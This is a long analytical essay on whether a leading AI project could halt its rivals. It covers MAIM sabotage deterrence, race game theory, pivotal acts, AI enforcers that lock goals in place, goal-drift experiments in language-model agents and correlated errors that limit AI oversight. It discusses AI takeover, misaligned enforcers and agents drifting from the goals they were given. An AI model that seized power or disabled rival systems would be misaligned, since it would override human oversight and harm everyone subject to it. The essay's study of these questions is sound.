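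The reader doubted that Singapore would be strong enough, because larger governments would be tempted to take the AI and the owners of the destroyed chips would demand compensation. Another participant replied that Singapore would be a much less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose.

That threat might protect the team once the machines were working and under its control. Before then, the laboratory would depend on staff who could report it, electricity that the government could cut off, and buildings that the police could enter.

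## Would rivals let it get that far?

If a leader's rivals expect the first superintelligence to end their independence, they have reason to act before it can stop them, while it is still an unfinished program in a data centre that a missile could reach.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known account of how rivals would respond. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

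The argument is that a government would see its survival at stake if a rival were about to build superintelligence. The rival could develop weapons nobody else could match if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A promise of peaceful use wouldn't remove either danger, so the government would threaten to wreck the project before the rival could finish.

A government might carry out the threat in stages, first secretly degrading the rival's training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, then destroying data centres or their power supply, and finally attacking targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side time to back down.

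The government also has to know when to act. The warning sign in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without any people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals could see one coming. They say the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories' security is too weak to keep out a determined state.

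The threat should deter countries because a project that rivals will wreck is hardly worth starting. A country could try to protect its project, but this would take time and money away from research and would show its rivals what it was planning. The country might do better to accept inspections and avoid the most alarming kinds of research. Since both sides make the same threat, neither can safely rush to build superintelligence.

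Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas a MAIM attack is preemptive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A country can be deterred without knowing who would sabotage its project, because the prospect of losing the project is enough.

### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves a little at a time. The leading country could advance in steps each too small to start a war over. If an American company's AI did half of the company's research in spring and two-thirds by autumn, China would have no obvious moment to strike.

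MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that an intelligence recursion is a very late warning, because it might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond. The plan also looks circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would recognise a national blackout as a hostile act, whereas companies openly train better models all the time. Governments would first have to start treating that training as a threat. Hendrycks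 and Khoja expect them to, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

A project might also survive the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a government could put its data centres underground or spread the training over many sites. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project. In the tabletop exercises it describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly.

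But a follower can prevent a halt without stopping the leader for good, as long as it keeps the lead too short for one. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months cuts the lead to one month, and the follower can try again later. The objection that sabotage only causes delay is therefore weaker when MAIM is meant to prevent a halt than when it is meant to prevent superintelligence altogether.

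MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of AI and require governments to risk conflict over something much further from an actual weapon.

Sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, which might deter China from trying one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

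Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They think agreed levels of escalation and regular talks would make war less likely. They are right that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even without a doctrine. But governments choose whether to threaten attacks and whether to leave their own data centres vulnerable, and those choices could make a frightened rival more or less likely to strike.

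Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This approach would be safer than MAIM if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. But if one country suddenly pulled ahead, the same protection would make its project harder to stop.

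### Would anyone carry it out?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

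The figures are one person's judgement, but they show where the prediction could fail. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might surprise them. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A government with this view has little reason to attack a data centre.

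A frightened government may still do nothing. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that preventive strikes have been rare, even when they would have made strategic sense. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. It is much harder to tell how close a country is to superintelligence than to a bomb, so leaders would have a better excuse to wait.

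### The Manhattan Trap

Racing might be a mistake even if nobody carried out a threat of sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. These proposals assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. The paper examines what else follows from these assumptions, without assessing whether they are true.

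If the scenario's assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The United States might also lose control of its AI. Progress fast enough to put one country's army far ahead of all others would leave little time to work out how to control the AI, and an AI that could defeat China's army could defeat America's too. Finally, even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence could use it to override their own country's courts and elections as easily as to defeat a foreign enemy.

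Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- The leader's rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the leader doesn't need to race either.
- The leader might keep its project secret, but its use of electricity, chips and researchers would probably give it away.
- The rivals might hold back from attacking because they think they can win. But this requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety work.

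Spying creates a similar dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, they keep up and the leader gains little, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

An advocate of racing could reply that a government may be alarmed enough to build its own superintelligence but not enough to start a war, since building is much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power. The leading country would have a reason to race and face only a modest risk of attack. This reply weakens the argument about war, but the dangers of losing control of the AI and of a domestic takeover remain.

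Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Neither country would give up 10 to get 2, but one that can't check what its rival is doing may race to avoid getting 0.

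They also give an example of how a race could start. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. It will go ahead because that is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the United States would do better to stop.

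### When does a halt turn restraint into a race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition. In their model, two countries each choose to develop advanced AI at a careful pace or a fast one. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either goes fast, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as war and uncontrolled AI. A country whose rival is being careful gains by going fast if

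(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the value of the extra chance of coming first. If the winner could halt everyone else, first place would be worth more and second place less, so *A* − *B* would grow.

For example, let *x* be 20% and *c* be 2. If the loser can still build its own AI, suppose that first place is worth 10 and second place 6. If the winner halts everyone else, suppose they are worth 14 and 2. One country can then expect these payoffs:

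| What the two countries do | Loser can still build AI | Winner halts everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 8 | 8 |
| It goes fast, its rival is careful | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Both go fast | 6 | 6 |
| It is careful, its rival goes fast | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Without a halt, a country that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too, because being careful gets it 8 and going fast gets it only 7.2. With a halt, going fast gets it 9.6, so it will go fast. Its rival reasons the same way, and they both end up with 6. With these numbers, going fast against a careful rival becomes the better choice when first place is worth about 6.7 more than second.

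Restraint is easier to maintain when countries choose their pace repeatedly. If advanced AI is probably still far off and careful development is more profitable in the meantime, a country has more to lose by provoking a race. This deterrent weakens as advanced AI gets closer.

The prospect of a halt can also draw a country into a race that its rival has already started. Suppose that each superintelligence has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, worth −1 to both countries. If there is no catastrophe, a country gets 1 if it finishes first and 0.5 if its rival does, and each is equally likely to finish first if both race. If the winner halts everyone else, only one superintelligence will exist, so joining the race adds no danger. The second country can expect 0.4 if it joins and 0.2 if it stays out. Without a halt, both countries will build one if the second joins, and the risk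 of catastrophe rises to 36%. Joining is then worth only 0.12, so the country should stay out.

### When would self-interest favour a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful because its model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses adds no risk of its own but is less likely to win.

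For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and a small advantage usually decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, and a small advantage usually decides the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, so they face the trust dilemma again. Above the second threshold, each will pause even if the other races.

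The result depends heavily on how much worse governments think extinction would be than losing the race. If they think Chinese or American domination would be as bad as extinction, *C* is 0 and both race in all three situations. Katzke and Futerman treat those two outcomes as equally bad in their example, so their case for cooperation has to rely more on the other risks of racing, such as war. Roussel and colleagues' argument requires governments to believe that extinction would be considerably worse than losing.

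A lead gives the two sides different incentives. In the second situation, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would pause once *C* passed about 0.3, even if its rival raced. The follower would keep racing until *C* reached about 1.8, because it has little to lose by taking risks. A cautious leader could therefore pause while a desperate rival caught up.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, and cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They accept that the conditions for a moratorium still look limited. The public's fear matters only if leaders share it or are accountable to the public. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence later and win, so the model is better evidence for slow, careful development than for a permanent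 ban. They expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two countries.

### Does planning a halt make things worse?

A laboratory that plans to stop its rivals could provoke them years before it has a superintelligence. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people who debate pivotal acts focus on the act and overlook the earlier effects of intending to carry it out. A project that prepares to disable everyone else's computers will frighten other laboratories and governments, which may then race harder or refuse to cooperate on safety.

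The plan would also damage trust inside the laboratory. Staff who know that their employer means to use force against outsiders may wonder how it would treat them if they objected. A team that believes it must act first also has a strong reason to use its AI before checking that it is safe. Critch wanted outside institutions to take responsibility for any forceful measures.

One reader replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of the alternative. The reader noted that governments hadn't even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although that research has much less money in it and its danger is easier to understand. The reader thought a laboratory aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for everyone's reactions, but gave no calculation. Critch answered that the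 act can't be separated from the preparations for it.

As a compromise, another reader suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who unexpectedly became able to carry one out should do so. The reader argued that bad people would ignore a rule against it anyway, and that good people wouldn't need to race each other because each would be happy for another to go first. This works only if the laboratories agree on who is good. An American company and a Chinese one probably wouldn't, and neither could easily tell whether a rival was planning to impose a halt or was merely willing to.

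Critch's argument is strongest when the race is close, because frightened rivals have the time and ability to respond. It is weaker when a team gets far ahead by surprise, but that team would also have had less time to make sure its AI was safe.

### Would the followers combine?

Rivals too weak to stop a leader separately might be able to do it together. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire gets more land, science and soldiers, so it grows even faster. A player who gets ahead usually wins against the computer, but winning is much harder against other people because they see what is happening and form an alliance. Millidge expects advanced AIs to do the same. The leader could beat any one of them but not several at once, and the likely result is a few rival blocs of roughly equal strength. He makes an exception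 for cases of extremely fast growth.

The earlier model of AI capability shows why speed matters. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of five equal followers, growth is hyperbolic (*p* = 2), and the followers can add their capabilities together. Six months before the leader's modeled capability becomes infinite, the leader is only 1.5 times as capable as each follower, which would hardly alarm anyone. It overtakes all five combined about 23 days before that point. The followers would need to agree on an alliance while the danger still looked small, or form one within weeks.

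Rivals might not see the danger if the leader kept its best AIs to itself. Combining their strength may also be harder than the model assumes, since five mediocre AIs can't necessarily do the work of one brilliant one. They could more easily pool chips, money and weapons, but the United States has most of the world's AI chips, so an alliance of all the other countries would start with far fewer.

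Rivals' strongest leverage might be the supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could severely slow an American project by withholding the chipmaking machines, chips and memory it needs. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection, and all three might trust an American superintelligence more than a Chinese one.

The followers also have to trust each other. Whoever is second becomes the new leader if the alliance succeeds, and each member would prefer that the others risk confronting the leader. The leader can exploit this by offering some of them a share of its AI. Six rivals formed several alliances against the state of Qin, in what is now China, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes, threats and separate deals, and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

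Other alliances have succeeded after early failures. Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia one after another between 1805 and 1807. In 1813 all three fought him together, with British money. The following year they and Britain promised not to make peace separately, and Napoleon abdicated within weeks. His enemies had needed years and several lost wars to learn to cooperate, and the rivals of a leading AI project could expect to have far less time.

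## Would the halt last?

A leader that stopped its rivals would have to keep them stopped. Destroying chip factories could by itself delay rivals for a few years, because people would need time to rebuild. A halt lasting decades would have to outlive the governments that imposed it, and probably the people in them. A permanent halt would have to withstand anything people later did or discovered.

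Suppose that a halt has the same chance of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting then depends on that yearly risk:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

For the halt to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about one in ten million. No human institution has come close to a risk that low. Anyone who predicts a permanent halt therefore has to explain how AI could make the risk extremely small, or make it keep falling.

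### The case for permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that AI could do this. It concludes that AGI would make it possible to set up an institution that pursues almost any chosen goals for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Human institutions lose their goals because their members die, their successors want other things, and written rules don't cover every new situation. An AI doesn't age. It is a digital file, so people can copy it exactly, store the copies in different places and repair any damage. If it understood the purpose of its rules, it could also apply them to cases nobody had foreseen.

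The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would train an AI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then give it authority over the army and police, which would consist mostly of other AIs and robots. It would also store copies of the original AI in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the original would check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

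A ban on rival AI could be one clause of such a constitution, or all of it. The ban might not need a single ruler, since two countries could build the same kind of enforcer into a treaty, provided each could check the goals of the other's military AIs.

AI enforcers would also remove an old weakness of dictatorships. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime survives only if it can find loyal successors. Successors who learn about freer countries may lose faith in the regime, but a regime that isolates them falls behind its rivals. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the succession problem, and any move towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AIs than from people. MacAskill imagines Stalin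 filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. *Paths to singleton* goes further and claims that singletons are always stable. Surveillance can expose plots against a ruler, but it can't stop the ruler from changing their mind, which digital goals are meant to prevent.

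The argument that the halt would be permanent has four main premises: someone can build an AI whose goals stay the same, the checks catch any change in those goals before the changed AI can disable the checks, the AI keeps applying its goals sensibly as the world changes, and no outsider is strong enough to overthrow it. If the enforcer is a misaligned AI, the first premise is easier to meet in one respect, because the goals it keeps don't have to be the ones its builders intended.

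Finnveden and colleagues mainly discuss what would be possible. MacAskill also thinks somebody would probably try it, but he doesn't expect everything to be settled soon. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be.

### How copying protects a goal

To see why copies help, suppose that an enforcer keeps several copies of its goal and that each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. At the end of the year the copies vote, and the majority version overwrites the others. In the worst case, corrupted copies all vote the same way, so the enforcer loses its goal if more than half go wrong in one year. With three copies, the chance of this is

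3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. Now suppose that each copy still has a 1% risk, but that a tenth of it comes from something that corrupts every copy at once, such as a flaw in software they all use.

| Number of copies | Average time until the goal is lost, if failures are independent | If a tenth of the risk is shared |
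|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years | 800 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years | 990 years |
| 9 | 82 million years | 1,000 years |

The shared flaw strikes about once in a thousand years however many copies there are, so adding copies soon stops helping.

It is fairly easy to make storage failures independent, because disks on different continents rarely break at the same moment, but it is harder to do this for errors of judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they ran one model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely improved the results. An enforcer that consulted copies of the same original AI would have much the same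 problem.

Using different AIs would help, but less than one might hope. Li and Hai estimated an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their simplest model, if each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, infinitely many voters would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

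*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for instance whether one followed from the other. Their average correlation was 0.391, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The problem may get worse as AI improves, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

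An enforcer would be far more capable than these models and should make fewer mistakes. But opponents would be looking for its mistakes, and a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool all the others.

Error correction also preserves any flaw in the original goal. If the goal defined AI as something that runs on chips, the enforcer might not stop somebody from building a thinking machine out of living nerve cells, because every copy would have the same definition.

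### Would the enforcer change?

Experiments with AI agents give some early evidence about whether goals drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its goal during long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed investments for a fictional hedge fund and was told to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to favour low-emission companies. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models kept to their goal for all 30 rounds.

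Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This suggests a weakness in MacAskill's plan, since an original AI that has to read a changed AI's records to check it might pick up the change itself. However, a short trading game can't show what a superintelligence would do over centuries.

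The original AI would also become outdated. If the enforcer needed better AI to keep up with evaders, each new system would have to pass the goal on to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem for promises that the United States might build into its AI. A system would have to refuse to help develop any successor that lacked the same promise. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survived 100 handovers would be about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, each handover would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

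Making the enforcer's goals permanent also conflicts with being able to correct them. If nobody can change the goals, nobody can fix a mistake in them, but if the enforcer's operators can change them, the halt lasts only as long as the operators continue to support it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review, he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he explains that software decays even though it doesn't age. Programmers keep adapting it to new hardware and demands, and each change tends to tie together parts that were separate. Further changes become harder until somebody replaces the whole system. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, firms and empires, and cites a 2023 study that found premodern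 states became more vulnerable as they aged. He suggests that a world government might decay too.

Defenders of lock-in can answer that software decays because people keep changing it, and a file that nobody edits stays the same. An enforcer with one narrow job might need few changes. But that job may soon widen if people keep inventing new ways to build AI.

### Can any agent hold the future fixed?

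Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* goes further than Hanson and rejects permanence altogether. It gives three reasons to think that an agent that tried to rule the world would lose its values and then break apart.

The first is that values depend on ideas that stop fitting the world as it changes. Eighteenth-century Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but the society they built on it has made the idea much less clear. An AI that transformed the world would blur the ideas behind its own values much faster.

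An AI's original rules can stop making sense as the world changes. This is a serious problem for an AI that has to enforce a whole constitution, but less so for one that only has to stop rivals. A halt might reduce the problem by slowing change. However, the leader exempts itself from the halt, so its own AI could keep transforming the world until the rules no longer made sense.

Palladium's second reason is internal conflict. Any large agent has to divide its work, and the parts then compete for resources even if they share ultimate values, as military branches and government agencies do. A world ruler has no outside enemy to make its parts cooperate.

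A defender of the lock-in case could also reply that officials compete partly because they care about their own careers and budgets, whereas AIs copied from one original might care only about their common goal. This assumes their training worked, and AIs with different jobs could still disagree about what the goal required. But a split between them might not end the halt. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968, yet both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

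The third reason is mathematical. Researchers at MIRI hoped to design agents that could prove they would keep their values and cooperate with copies of themselves. They ran into theorems such as Gödel's and Löb's, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. Palladium takes the researchers' failure as a sign that stable rational agency may be impossible.

These theorems limit what can be proved, but a lasting halt needs only a very low chance of failure. Banks keep accurate records on computers that can't prove their own consistency, and a computer can compare a file with a stored original without any self-knowledge. Proof would be more valuable if an AI had to decide whether a much more intelligent successor shared its goals, because it couldn't simply compare the two.

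Palladium also says that, as an exception, values can be fairly stable when they come directly from a system's need to survive and spread. This supports the case for a lasting halt, because an enforcer has to stop rivals to survive, whatever else it wants. The halt might therefore continue even if the enforcer's other goals changed completely.

### From ten years to forever

A temporary halt could become permanent if it were repeatedly extended. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government can at first secure its power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill expects leaders to keep doing this because power helps them protect whatever they value.

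Whether the halt lasts forever depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. If the risk is 10% in every period, the chance of getting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it approaches zero as more periods pass. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Better predictions would help rulers avoid mistakes. Rulers could also design new people and AIs to support them. Eventually civilisation might reach "technological maturity", when almost everything has been discovered and no new invention can upset the order. Hanson's evidence of decay suggests that the risk instead grows with age. But ancient states had none of the technologies that MacAskill describes, and most of them had neighbours that could conquer them.

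MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because rulers may be able to change course but never choose to. A halt could last in the same way, even if someone could lift it at any time.

### Evasion and deliberate lifting

The enforcer has to catch almost everyone who tries to build a rival AI, every year. If people make 1,000 attempts a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. The halt would then have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but almost no chance of lasting 1,000. As training needs less compute, more people can try. One success might not end the halt, though, if the enforcer was far enough ahead to find the new AI and shut it down.

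The AI's operators could also lift the halt on purpose. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AIs have done a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Making these agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements came into force four years after that.

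An expiry date might make a halt more acceptable to rivals for the same reason. But it doesn't guarantee the halt will end, because the people who benefit from the halt may be the ones who vote on whether to renew it. Britain's Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 for only three years, and has renewed it ever since.

### A halt that buys no time

Many people who favour a halt want it to give a careful team time to design a more powerful AI. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that the team might rush anyway because of "internal time pressure", which comes from disputes among its own members.

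The essay describes a hypothetical group of people who increase their own intelligence in stages, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that removes every threat from competing projects, copies their minds into a computer and gives them unlimited time to work. They can vote by majority to launch a "sovereign" AI that would reorganise the world, or to take away a member's vote.

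The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. If the enhancements continue, the next generation will be more intelligent and may have different values again. The recently enhanced members' best chance of influencing the sovereign AI is to launch it immediately, using an existing design in which nobody has yet found a serious flaw. As the most intelligent people in the group, they may be able to persuade the others to agree.

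A group that can build such an AI isn't necessarily good at judging whether the world would be better for it. The essay compares this to the difference between landing someone on the Moon and predicting how the landing would affect society. It also describes a flaw that people overlooked for years in a well-known proposal, in which an AI would follow a negotiated compromise between everyone's idealised wishes. The compromise would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake.

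This scenario depends on many things happening, which makes it less likely, according to the essay itself. The essay's second example requires only ordinary politics. Suppose a large population controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI if two-thirds vote for it. If 70% favour one design but their share is falling by one percentage point a year, they will lose their two-thirds majority in a little over three years. Even if the halt on outside projects is permanent, they have only that long to check the design.

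The limited AI could enforce a waiting period of, say, 50 years before any launch. But the rule would achieve little if the same majority could repeal it, and if nobody could repeal it, people would have to wait even in an emergency. A faction that expected to lose might try to break the halt by leaking the AI's weights or helping outsiders build their own.

A commenter objected that a pivotal act must buy ample time. If so, nobody can tell whether stopping all rivals is a pivotal act without knowing how the people in charge will get along afterwards.

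### Space and outside threats

Bostrom's definition of a singleton excludes a government that rules the whole Earth if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach.

Space colonies could threaten the halt early on. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. An enforcer would have to stop unauthorised launches or get its own AIs to the other stars first.

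Settlements around other stars would be hard to supervise from Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so an enforcer would learn of a forbidden project there more than four years late, and its response would take at least another four years to arrive. For a settlement 10,000 light years away, the total delay would be at least 20,000 years. Each settlement would therefore need its own enforcer with its own set of copies, and those copies would carry any flaw in the original.

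MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, a colony that escaped could build its own AI and keep it. But the colony couldn't conquer the enforcer's systems, so the halt could continue there indefinitely. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests rules to delay space settlement, such as requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, so that people have time to decide how to share space. A leader might want similar rules so that nobody could get out of reach.

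Outsiders can end an arrangement that looks secure from within. In the 1630s Japan's rulers banned their subjects from going abroad and limited foreign trade to a few places. The policy lasted more than 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and the government agreed to open its ports. An enforcer that controlled the whole Earth would have no outsiders nearby. Hanson expects it would eventually have to compete with alien civilisations, but not for roughly a billion years.

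*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) lists events that no agent could prevent, such as the universe running out of usable energy, or a change in the vacuum of space that destroys everything it reaches. Strictly speaking, then, no singleton could last forever. But these events would also destroy everyone else, so a halt could still last as long as anyone was left to build an AI.

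## Would such a halt make the world safer?

A halt that lasted for centuries would also preserve the political order that enforced it. A good order could protect people from many dangers, but if the order was bad, nobody outside it would be strong enough to change it.

### What a single authority could prevent

The simplest argument for a halt is that every new AI project is another chance to build a misaligned superintelligence. A halt removes those chances. It also removes the pressure to hurry, since a developer with no rivals can spend an extra year on testing without falling behind.

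Bostrom listed broader advantages in his 2005 essay on singletons. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to settle space. In Hanson's model of such a race, rival settlers would burn up resources that everyone might have shared. A singleton could also keep competition from shaping future generations in ways nobody wants.

One item on the list counts against the end-of-history scenario. Bostrom wanted to avoid one state or small group gaining a decisive lead in technology and using it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. He thought a singleton created before anyone had such a lead might share the benefits more fairly. A halt imposed by the winner of an AI race would come too late, because the winner would already have that lead.

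Most of these benefits, such as nuclear disarmament, also require an authority that does much more than stop rival AIs.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

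His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but the physicists who first thought of a chain reaction couldn't have known that. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the glass.

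Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

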